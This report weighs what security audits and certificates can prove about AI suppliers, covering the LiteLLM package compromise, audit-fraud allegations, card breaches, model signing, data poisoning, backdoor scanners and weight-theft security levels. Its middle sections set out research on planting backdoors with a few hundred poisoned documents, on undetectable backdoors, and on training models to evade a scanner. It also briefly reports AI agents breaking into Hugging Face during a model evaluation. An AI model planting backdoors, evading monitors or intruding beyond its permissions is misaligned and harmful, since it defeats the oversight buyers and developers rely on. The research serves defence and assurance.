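LiteLLM is a library that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through a single interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of it on PyPI, a collection of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they appeared designed to steal passwords and keys from the computers that ran them. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. A week later, according to TechInformed, PyPI was recording about 3.5 million LiteLLM downloads a day. That rate would mean about 97,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many would have been of older, safe versions.

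LiteLLM said on its website at the time that it had SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. (A Type 2 report covers how well controls worked over a period, while a Type 1 report covers their design on a single date.) Digital Today reports that LiteLLM had twice hired Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing for such audits, to help it get certified.

Days before the attack, an anonymous writer accused Delve of faking its customers' compliance (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer claims to work for one of those customers and bases much of the case on 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts. Of these, 493 contain the same awkward sentence about the audited company's infrastructure. The 259 Type 2 reports also have identical tests and results. In every one, the auditor could not test certain controls because the company had had no security incidents, no significant changes among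 key staff and no departing customers.

Identical results are much harder to explain than identical lists of controls, which would not be surprising. Even if each company had only a 2% chance of a significant change among its key staff during the audit period, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be about 1 in 190.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the main accusations.

| Question | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply |
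|---|---|---|
| Who writes the reports? | Delve generates them, including the auditor's conclusions | Independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports |
| Why are the reports so similar? | Delve copies a single template | Compliance platforms use standard sets of controls, and auditors supply the templates |
| Are the auditors independent? | They approve whatever Delve gives them | They are established, accredited firms, and customers can choose their own |
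| Is the evidence genuine? | Delve supplies minutes of board meetings that never took place | These are draft templates, which customers must review and edit |

Delve and DeepDelver agree that the customer receives a draft report before the auditor does any testing. The main question is whether the auditor then really tests the controls. DeepDelver compares the draft and final reports for two companies, finds no difference in the text apart from the auditor's signature, and says the same is true of the other companies' reports. If that is true, it would be strong evidence against Delve's account, because an auditor who had really tested hundreds of companies would surely have changed something. But DeepDelver is anonymous and chose which comparisons to show.

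The alleged prices also leave little money for testing. DeepDelver's employer negotiated Delve's price for a SOC 2 report down from $15,000 to $6,000, including ISO 27001 and a simulated attack. DeepDelver also claims that a director of one audit firm offered to arrange both audits for less than $2,000. Plants in Gujarat similarly paid auditors much less than a proper audit should have cost.

A compliance platform that refers customers to auditors can also worsen the auditors' incentives. In the earlier payoff example, an assessor gained $30,000 by passing a client it should have failed. If one platform had referred ten such clients, and a strict report could lose the assessor all of them, the gain from passing the client would be $300,000. The assessor would then be better off being honest only if the chance of exposure were above 30%.

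Customers may have little reason to expose a lenient audit. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and stayed silent when software based on those policies gave a potential buyer false answers. The company became unhappy with Delve when buyers began to ask for proof.

The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, has since dropped it. Delve offered its customers free repeat audits. According to a timeline from Infinity Compliance, Delve's chief executive apologised and acknowledged operational gaps during rapid growth, which is not an admission of fraud. Accorp, the audit firm named in many of the leaked drafts, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate. Analytics Drift reports that no regulator had taken formal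 action by 4 April 2026.

None of this establishes that LiteLLM's own certificates were unreliable. LiteLLM left Delve and has since obtained a new SOC 2 Type 2 report, which an independent auditor validated, according to LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. The new report cannot show whether the old one was accurate, because LiteLLM rebuilt much of its release process between the two.

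### Whether an honest audit would have protected LiteLLM

*Security Townhall Updates* (2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff, traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically in its release process. Attackers had already compromised Trivy and used it to obtain the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) also links the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises. Dholakia and Jaff describe three weaknesses in the release process. The last column below is a judgement about what a competent SOC 2 or ISO 27001 auditor would have checked.

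| Weakness | Control that would have helped | Would an auditor have checked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and publishing shared one environment | Separate environments | Perhaps, as part of limiting access |
| Long-lived publishing credentials were available to the scanner | Short-lived credentials, issued only for publishing | Perhaps, as part of managing passwords and keys |
| The process did not specify which version of Trivy to use | A fixed version that LiteLLM had verified | Probably only if LiteLLM had listed this as a control |

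Separate environments would probably have stopped this attack if they had kept the publishing credentials away from the scanner. But both frameworks give a company considerable freedom to choose its controls, so an honest auditor could have passed LiteLLM with all three weaknesses. TechInformed cites a SOC 2 criterion under which auditors can report that the way a company manages its vendors is not working. That might have helped, but a company's vendor list may not include a free tool that its release process downloads.

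Even if every allegation against Delve is true, a genuine audit might not have prevented the attack. The case shows how a general certification can miss a specific weakness at least as much as it shows the harm of a false assessment. The attackers also got in through a security scanner, a kind of tool that security standards encourage companies to use. Each added control can bring in another supplier that someone could compromise.

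The missing controls do not seem to have been especially hard to add. LiteLLM released a clean version six days after the attack, using a new release process with isolated environments. A more specific standard could require such controls, and an assessor could check most of them in the release settings.

Customers who had specified an older version of the LiteLLM library did not receive the altered versions. Neither did users of LiteLLM's official packaged version, which specifies the versions of the software it depends on. Specifying versions would have been more useful to a buyer than checking whether LiteLLM had a certificate.

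### Hugging Face's certificate

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the incident happened during an evaluation of its own models.

Hugging Face said it had a SOC 2 Type 2 certificate both before the break-in, on its *Security* page in November 2025, and after it, in its *Storage Buckets* documentation in late July 2026. The company does not seem to hold ISO 27001, according to an unofficial answer in the forum thread *Does Hugging Face have ISO/IEC 27001?*.

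The scope of the SOC 2 certificate is less clear. Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints (dedicated) documentation* lists two certified services: the Hub, the company's main platform, and Inference Endpoints, which runs models for customers. The break-in started in the systems that process datasets. These appear to support the Hub, so the auditor may well have examined them, but Hugging Face does not appear to have said so publicly. The full report describes the scope and the controls tested, but companies usually share it only with customers and others who request it.

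The repairs suggest which controls fell short. Hugging Face fixed flaws in how it processed datasets, replaced stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what could run on its clusters (groups of linked computers). It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had moved between clusters over a weekend, so responses outside working hours may have been slower before the change.

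A general audit could easily miss a flaw in dataset processing, because finding it requires close study of one company's software. SOC 2 audits more typically cover access to credentials and response to alerts. If these were in scope, the auditor may have missed a weakness, or the controls may have met the criteria without being strong enough for this attacker. The agents carried out many thousands of actions, and a response time adequate against human intruders may be too slow against them. The public evidence is therefore not enough to attribute the break-in to a false assessment, a lapse or a gap in scope.

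The company's monitoring system detected the break-in, and the company verified that its published software was clean. It gave a weaker assurance about the public models and datasets on its platform, reporting only that it had found no evidence of tampering. The agents reached some internal datasets and credentials. Without a comparable uncertified platform, nobody can tell whether the controls behind the certificate limited the damage.

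### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems, a US card payment processor, passed an assessment against the payment card industry's security standard in April 2008. It suffered a breach that year and disclosed it in January 2009. McCarthy Tétrault's *Heartland Security Breach* reports that thieves may have taken up to 130 million card numbers.

In March 2009, Visa removed Heartland and another processor, RBS WorldPay, from its list of compliant companies. Credit Union Times' *Visa Pulls Heartland From Security Standard Compliant List* (2009) quotes Visa as basing this decision on "compromise event findings", meaning what the breaches had revealed.

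Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009) states that Heartland fell out of compliance sometime after the April 2008 assessment. That would mean its controls lapsed, but the account does not identify which ones or when. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, later said the company's assessors had let it down, which would mean the assessment was poor. Visa and Carr each had an interest in blaming someone else.

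After losing its compliant status, Heartland continued to process Visa payments on probation, with stricter assessments and monitoring, according to *Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach but what about RBS WorldPay* (2009). It was back on the list of compliant companies on 4 May, less than two months after its removal. The breach itself cost Heartland much more than the loss of status. Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement* (2010) describes a settlement in which Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to compensate card issuers.

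The US retailer Target also passed its assessment, in September 2013, according to its chief executive. About two months later, thieves began copying card numbers from its shops, and they took roughly 40 million. Staff of a US Senate committee later concluded that Target had apparently failed to respond to several automated warnings. The assessor could have been right that Target had a monitoring system, even though Target's staff did not act on its warnings. The public record does not establish how Target handled warnings in September, so it is unclear whether this was a later lapse or a weakness that the assessor should have found.

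### Why nobody can refute the industry's claim

In March 2009, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, Ellen Richey, said that no breached company had yet been found compliant with the card standard at the time of its breach. Others in the industry have made similar claims. The claim could well be true, because controls lapse, but it is very weak evidence that compliance prevents breaches.

One reason is that hardly any company may be fully compliant on a given day. If a company met each of the 340 items in the card standard's longest questionnaire on 99% of days, and failures were independent, it would meet all of them on only about 3% of days. If 20 such companies were breached, and compliance made no difference to the risk, there would be about an even chance that none of them was fully compliant. In practice, failures probably cluster in careless companies, so full compliance would be more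 common than this. But investigators also search a breached company much more thoroughly than an assessor searches one that seems healthy, so they find more failures.

Withdrawing a firm's compliant status after a breach is a more serious problem, because it removes the cases that could refute the claim. If 60 of 1,000 certified firms and 60 of 1,000 uncertified firms suffer a breach, and the industry then reclassifies every breached firm as non-compliant, no compliant firm will count as breached, even though both groups had the same breach rate.

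| | Compliant firms | Non-compliant firms |
|---|---|---|
| Status on the day before the breach | 60 breaches among 1,000 (6%) | 60 breaches among 1,000 (6%) |
| Status after reclassification | 0 breaches among 940 (0%) | 120 breaches among 1,060 (11.3%) |

The certificate had no effect in this example, but reclassification makes it appear to offer perfect protection. A buyer could not have benefited from that apparent protection, because all 1,000 certified firms looked equally safe before the breaches.

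RBS WorldPay's reply to Visa shows how hard it is for a breached company to contest its new status. In a statement quoted by SC Media, the company said it had made no material system changes that would have undermined its certification. If its controls were still working as they had at the assessment, either the assessment was wrong or the company was compliant when the attackers got in. Its controls could also have lapsed without a system change, for instance if staff had stopped reading the logs. The company had an interest in denying fault, but Visa's announcement did not identify any requirement the company had failed to meet.

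Visa had good reason to remove both companies, since other businesses should not rely on a certificate when there is evidence that the holder's security has failed. If investigators show after a breach that the attackers exploited a gap the standard forbids, this is evidence that the missing control matters, but it doesn't show that the certificate was reliable, because the company held it despite the gap.

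A card company could test the industry's claim by keeping a permanent record of each breached firm's compliance status on the day before the breach. It could also have the same investigators examine a random sample of unbreached firms just as thoroughly, without knowing which firms had been breached. If nearly all the unbreached firms were also non-compliant, the claim about breached firms could be true without showing that compliance makes a firm safer.

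## What can be tested about data poisoning and model tampering

An assessor can check quickly and almost conclusively whether an AI model has been altered after training. Poisoned training data is much harder to test for, because a model's weights are billions of numbers with no readable link to the documents that shaped them.

### Signed model files

Developers can protect a finished model with a digital signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for this from the industry group behind Scorecard. Signing and checking take three steps:

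1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the model. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one byte of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one.
2. The software lists the files and their hashes in a manifest. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the developer should hold.
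3. The buyer's software uses the matching public key to check that the developer signed this exact manifest. It then recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the manifest.

If someone edited or swapped a listed file after signing, step 3 fails. The table shows what this check can and cannot catch.

| What happened | Does the buyer's check fail? |
|---|---|
| Someone edited the weights on a download site | Yes |
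| Someone edited a settings file that the manifest does not list | No |
| A thief stole the private key and signed an altered model | No |
| An employee altered the training code | No |
| Someone poisoned the training data | No |

In the last two cases, the developer signs a model that is already compromised. The signature correctly shows the buyer that the developer released the model, but not how it was trained. An attacker who takes over the release process, as in the LiteLLM case, might also be able to get a valid signature.

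Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes a partial remedy for stolen keys. The training system would obtain a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and each signature would go into a public log. A company that watches the log could then notice if an insider signed a model in its name.

Incomplete manifests are a more ordinary problem. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that developers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out the templates that wrap a user's request. Signing the whole release and checking it whenever the model runs would prevent the attack that paper studies. Buyers also often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, so the file no longer matches the developer's hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this the "verifiability gap". A buyer can deal with it by checking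 the original and then signing its own compressed version.

A model's signature helps detect tampering only if someone checks it. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), checking the signatures at download remains a manual step. An assessor can test signature checking by changing one byte in a copy of a signed model and seeing whether the supplier's systems refuse to load it.

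### Malicious code in model files

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates tampering with a model's weights from hiding malicious code in its files, and treats ordinary malware scanners as the first line of defence against such code. Scanners can miss code they do not recognise, so accepting only formats that store numbers and cannot hold executable code is safer. An assessor can check every file's format and submit a harmless test file to see whether the scanner catches it.

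Attackers can also hide a backdoor in a model's structure, for example in the functions between its layers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes these backdoors as relatively easy to discover. Most models use well-known published designs, so a reviewer can ask the supplier to justify any departure from them.

### Records of training data

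An assessor can confirm that each dataset in a supplier's records has a source, a date, a hash and a named person who approved it. Comparing the stored data with the hashes would reveal changes made after approval, but not poison already in the data when the developer collected it.

It is also hard to prove that the records describe the data the developer actually used. The signing format can cover datasets as well as weights, but fuller information about training data sources is still planned. A signed list of datasets does not prove that the developer trained the model on only those datasets. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) says that current methods lack an efficient way to tie records of training data cryptographically to the resulting model. A dishonest developer could therefore show the assessor a clean dataset and train on another.

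The Department of Defense guide to AI cybersecurity matches attacks on AI to existing security controls but lets each organisation decide which controls are appropriate and feasible. Two systems could therefore both follow the guide and have quite different protection for their training data.

### Why a percentage of clean data is a poor control

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a strong reason not to write a standard that requires a minimum percentage of training data, such as 99.9%, to come from vetted sources. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

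At every model size, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. It was no weaker against the largest models, although they trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If a standard allowed 0.1% of this data to come from unvetted sources, an attacker could insert about 155,000 documents of the average length used in the experiment, more than 600 times the 250 needed. To leave room for fewer than 250, the standard would have to require vetting of more than 99.9998% of the data. If the pattern holds for larger models, the allowed share would have to shrink as developers used more data.

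Reading a sample of the data would not help much either. Suppose the 260 billion tokens come from 260 million documents, and 250 of those are poisoned. A random sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 1% chance of including a poisoned one. For a 95% chance, the assessor would have to read about 3.1 million documents, and would still need to recognise the poison.

The main experiment tested only one behaviour, producing gibberish, which is of limited use to most attackers. Souly and colleagues also ran smaller tests of other behaviours. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for a backdoor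 that makes an AI agent leak credentials.

These results do not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant any behaviour in any model. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading models. The researchers also assumed that the attacker could get documents into the training data, but a real developer might filter some of them out. Further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor, though how quickly depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison.

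A standard would do better to limit the number of documents that any one outsider can contribute, although no safe limit is known. In this experiment 100 documents were too few, but that number might be enough for other behaviours, and an attacker could spread documents over many sources. An assessor could also test the developer's data filter by adding 250 harmless marked documents to the incoming data and counting how many reach the training set. This would show how well the filter handles such documents, but an attacker would try to write ones that look more ordinary.

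### Control over training

Reese and colleagues warn that insiders can plant triggers and poison datasets more easily than outsiders can. An assessor can test which accounts are able to change the training data and code, and try to make a change from an account that should not have permission. But a model may have finished training months before the assessor arrives, in which case the assessor has to rely on logs from the training period.

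Rerunning part of the training would provide stronger evidence. If a developer keeps its code, its data in the original order and regular saved copies of the model, an assessor can start from one copy, repeat the next stretch of training and compare the result with the following copy. Souly and colleagues resumed training from saved copies of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published everything needed to reproduce it. Few commercial developers are likely to be so open, and small differences between computers can make an exact match difficult. A successful rerun would show that the developer used the recorded data for that stretch, but the data could still contain poison.

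### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get the model to approve any application by changing a few digits. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the bank may have no practical way to detect this backdoor.

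They have two main results, which make different assumptions about what the bank can examine.

| | If the bank can only query the model | If the bank can also examine the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) | Two simple types of classifier |
| Mathematical assumption | Nobody can forge digital signatures | No efficient method can solve certain hard problems, such as some involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) |

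In the first construction, the model misbehaves only when small details of the input contain a valid digital signature. To find such an input by testing, the bank would have to forge a signature. This proof does not rule out finding the backdoor by examining the weights.

The second construction is more worrying for an assessor. The company uses the agreed training method on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method needs. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. The proof covers two types of model that are much simpler than a language model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites later work that extends undetectability to larger image models.

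Both constructions require a dishonest developer, or someone with similar control over the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an outsider who can only poison data is in a weaker position when the attack works through the labels on training examples. If those examples can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can train another model to recognise it too, so the attacker cannot have the kind of protection that a secret key provides. But an assessor usually has no examples of the trigger, so this result does not provide a practical test.

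Developers could in principle prove that they carried out the agreed training correctly, using random numbers that the buyer supplied. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. This approach also suits only buyers who can specify the whole training method, and many hire a developer because they lack that expertise. Most purchases will therefore probably still require inspecting who controlled the training.

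### What TrojAI found

Many attackers will use cruder backdoors than these, and scanners may find them. The largest test of such scanners was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers submitted detection software, and NIST ran it on models the researchers had not seen, some clean and some with backdoors.

TrojAI measured success mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The most successful approach was trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. Reese and colleagues list its results for 17 rounds of the contest. The best team scored at least 0.91 in 15 of them, and the lowest winning score was 0.71, for models that classify network traffic.

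These AUC scores do not directly give detection and false-alarm rates. If a detector's scores for clean and backdoored models followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 would catch about 63% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. It would need an AUC of about 0.98 to catch 90% at the same false-alarm rate.

On language models, the four best detectors scored a perfect AUC of 1, but the test was easier than a real assessment would be. The organisers made the test models by fine-tuning existing ones, because training from scratch was too expensive, and Reese and colleagues say that this makes detection significantly easier. The triggers were also fixed phrases that worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and at worst was roughly equal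 to guessing.

That is a serious weakness, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may not need it to work every time. The sample of 12 is small, and less reliable backdoors were nearly as easy to detect as reliable ones in an earlier round with question-answering models. But *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* also found that detection depends heavily on how the attacker plants the backdoor.

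False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models can learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and some of these shortcuts make a model respond to particular inputs much as a backdoor would. Reese and colleagues call them "natural Trojans". A detector that flags one has found a real weakness, but certifiers who treated it as evidence of sabotage would accuse an innocent supplier.

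Reese and colleagues recommend that a red team (staff who attack their own organisation's systems) or a certification body test AI models before critical use. They also conclude that nobody can yet be sure of removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model. A supplier whose model fails the test may therefore have to replace it.

### Newer scanners for language models

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, can look for a backdoor without prior information about its trigger or effect. It first uses special formatting tokens to make the model repeat fragments of its training data, since backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. It then looks for phrases that capture the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable.

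Two methods published in November 2026 examine how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. Khilar's method looks for words to which the weights have become unusually sensitive. Bulut's method, described in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), condenses the changes into a one-page summary and has a language model judge whether anything looks suspicious. The table gives their main results, along with Khilar's figures for the Microsoft scanner.

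| Scanner | Size of models tested | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 (88%) | None |
| Bulut | 270 million | 40 of 47 (85%) | 7 of 320 (2.2%) |
| Khilar | About 360 million | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 6 in a separate test |

The rates are not directly comparable because each scanner was tested on different backdoors. Khilar's false-alarm result is also very uncertain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a third of all clean models would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of six.

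Each scanner has large blind spots. Microsoft's works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested it on six models with backdoors that make them write varying insecure code, and it found a working trigger in most but not all of them. Bulut's method caught none of 48 backdoors in adapters, small add-ons that developers often use to fine-tune a model cheaply. When the language model used in Bulut's method instead read a summary of how each fine-tuned model's outputs differed on six example tasks, it caught 41 of the 48.

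Bulut's experiment also shows that an assessor needs to know what the supplier was supposed to change. The backdoor made a model's code contact a different web address, which could be sabotage or a server move the customer had requested. When the instructions described the change as intended, the scanner flagged only 1 of the 47 models.

More fundamentally, attackers can adapt. Khilar added the scanner's measurement to training as a penalty, so the models learned to keep their scores low. The scanner then failed to identify the trigger in any of them, although the backdoor still worked every time and the models were as accurate as before. Bulut did not test attackers who know the method. An assessor could keep some scanning methods secret, as TrojAI did with its test models, but would have to replace any that leaked.

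### Most flagged models would be clean

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models but also flags 5% of clean ones. The table shows what would happen with 100,000 models.

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
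| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,085 flagged models, 90, or 1.8%, have a backdoor. With Bulut's detection and false-alarm rates, the share would still be just under 4%. For at least half of the flagged models to have a backdoor, the scanner in the example would have to flag no more than about 0.09% of clean models. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate was that low, researchers would have to scan about 3,300 clean models with no false alarms, roughly ten times as many as Bulut used.

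The share of flagged models that actually have a backdoor depends heavily on how common backdoors are. If 1 in 10 of the models scanned had one, two thirds of those flagged would be backdoored. Scanning is therefore more informative for models already under suspicion, such as those from a developer that has just had a break-in.

False alarms also matter less if the assessor can check them. Some scanners suggest a likely trigger, which the assessor can try on the model in an isolated system. If the model then misbehaves, that is much stronger evidence than a scanner's score. A model that behaves normally in this test may still have a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases that closely resembled one model's trigger, but none set off the backdoor.

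A scanner can avoid false alarms by rarely reaching a verdict, which makes it less useful. Bulut cites a test in which two language models examined 103 public models that nobody had tampered with for the experiment. One flagged two of them, and the other flagged one and gave no verdict on the remaining 102. A certificate scheme should therefore count inconclusive results as well as false alarms.

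In the example, passing the scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. This holds only if attackers do not adapt. If they can run the scanner and release only models that pass, it will catch none of their backdoors, and buyers will learn almost nothing from a pass about the risk from those attackers.

### Claims a certificate could support

An assessor can check some claims with a test that gives a clear answer, but for others can only judge whether the developer's process makes a problem less likely.

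| Claim | Evidence an assessor could obtain |
|---|---|
| The buyer has the files that the developer signed | Test: verify the signature and hashes |
| The supplier's systems reject altered models | Test: submit an altered copy |
| Loading the files will not run hidden code | Test: confirm that the format cannot hold code; otherwise, scan for malware |
| Only certain people could change the training data and code | Test for current permissions; inspection of logs for the past |
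| The developer trained the model on the recorded data | Mainly inspection, with reruns of parts of the training where possible |
| Nobody poisoned the training data | Inspection of sources and filters, which can make poisoning less likely but cannot rule it out |
| The model has no backdoor | No test or inspection can establish this in general |

A certificate should therefore not state that a model is free of backdoors. It could report that a particular version of a scanner found no backdoors, and that the same scanner caught, say, 18 of 20 backdoors that the assessor had planted in similar models. A buyer could then judge how far to rely on the result, given the attackers it is worried about.

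The certificate should also include the hashes of the files that the assessor tested. If the developer later fine-tunes the model, the new weights will have a different hash, so the buyer will know that the scan results do not apply to them.

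## What can be tested about protection against weight theft

Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so signatures and scanners that can detect tampering cannot detect theft. An assessor instead has to judge whether a thief could get the files out, which depends on who the thief is.

### Levels defined by the attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) proposed five security levels (SLs) for developers of the most capable models. For each level, RAND specified the type of attacker a system should be able to stop and listed the measures it estimated were the minimum for doing so. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

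| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or attacking whoever is vulnerable | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them harder; two independent layers of security |
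| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services, which can each run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and analysed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024 and would probably need help from national security agencies. It cautioned that its lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

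CMMC is quite low on this scale. RAND includes the CMMC Level 3 measures as one item in its SL3 list, so a contractor could hold the top CMMC status and still lack the weight-specific SL3 measures. The top tier that Section 1513 calls for would presumably need to be above SL3.

A security level defined by which attackers it stops measures something different from a level based on the number of controls met. A CMMC contractor can miss several requirements and still receive a conditional status, but a thief needs only one way in. RAND gives the example of a system with otherwise comprehensive security and a second, less protected copy of the weights. Even a full set of controls may not be enough. Suppose a company defends each of ten routes to the weights, and each defence independently stops a certain attacker 95% of the time. The company would meet all ten requirements, but an attacker who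 tried every route would get in about 40% of the time.

An attacker-based level can also fall without any change at the company, because attackers acquire new tools. An assessor has to infer the level by observing security measures and test results and predicting how a particular attacker would fare against those measures.

That prediction is hard to check because RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, without saying how likely. If a system had a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, states making 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticises the developer Anthropic for not setting a quantitative threshold that its security measures must meet.

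### What developers claim and who has checked

Anthropic uses its own scale. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which included more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for access that soon expires. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

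ASL-3 is narrower than SL3. Both cover criminal groups and corporate spies, but SL3 also covers insiders in general, while ASL-3 covers only "basic" insiders, who neither have nor can request access to systems that process the weights. Employees who can get that access are best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic excluded them from the standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3, and Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision. Before that, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The approval system still makes theft harder for employees who can get access, but the company does not claim that its standard would stop them.

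Outsiders have checked parts of this programme. Auditors reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements, and Anthropic hires testers to simulate attacks. It also holds SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certificates. But Anthropic's account of ASL-3 does not include the auditors' findings or how often the testers succeeded, so it tells a buyer little about the results of these checks.

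Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also required it to publish regular risk reports. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the first report's section on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim about that risk (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). The review did not cover weight security. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, the power to request outside reviews, which could include one of weight security.

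Anthropic's second risk report, published in August, lists ten controls on its weights but redacts caveats on six, without identifying which six, according to a security blog's summary (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Readers therefore cannot tell whether, for instance, some staff can bypass the two-person rule. Anthropic has good reason to hide such details from attackers, but an outside assessor could read the full version and report whether the exceptions undermine the claimed level.

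Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI and Google DeepMind is harder because developers' public commitments differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some developers commit to protecting weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitments on security. Anthropic says that no leading developer, including itself, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of unknown software flaws. This claim is consistent with RAND's assessment, but Anthropic presumably cannot inspect its competitors' defences.

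### Work towards the highest level

The most detailed work on SL5 comes from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies. OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed, though this does not mean their companies have adopted the result. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

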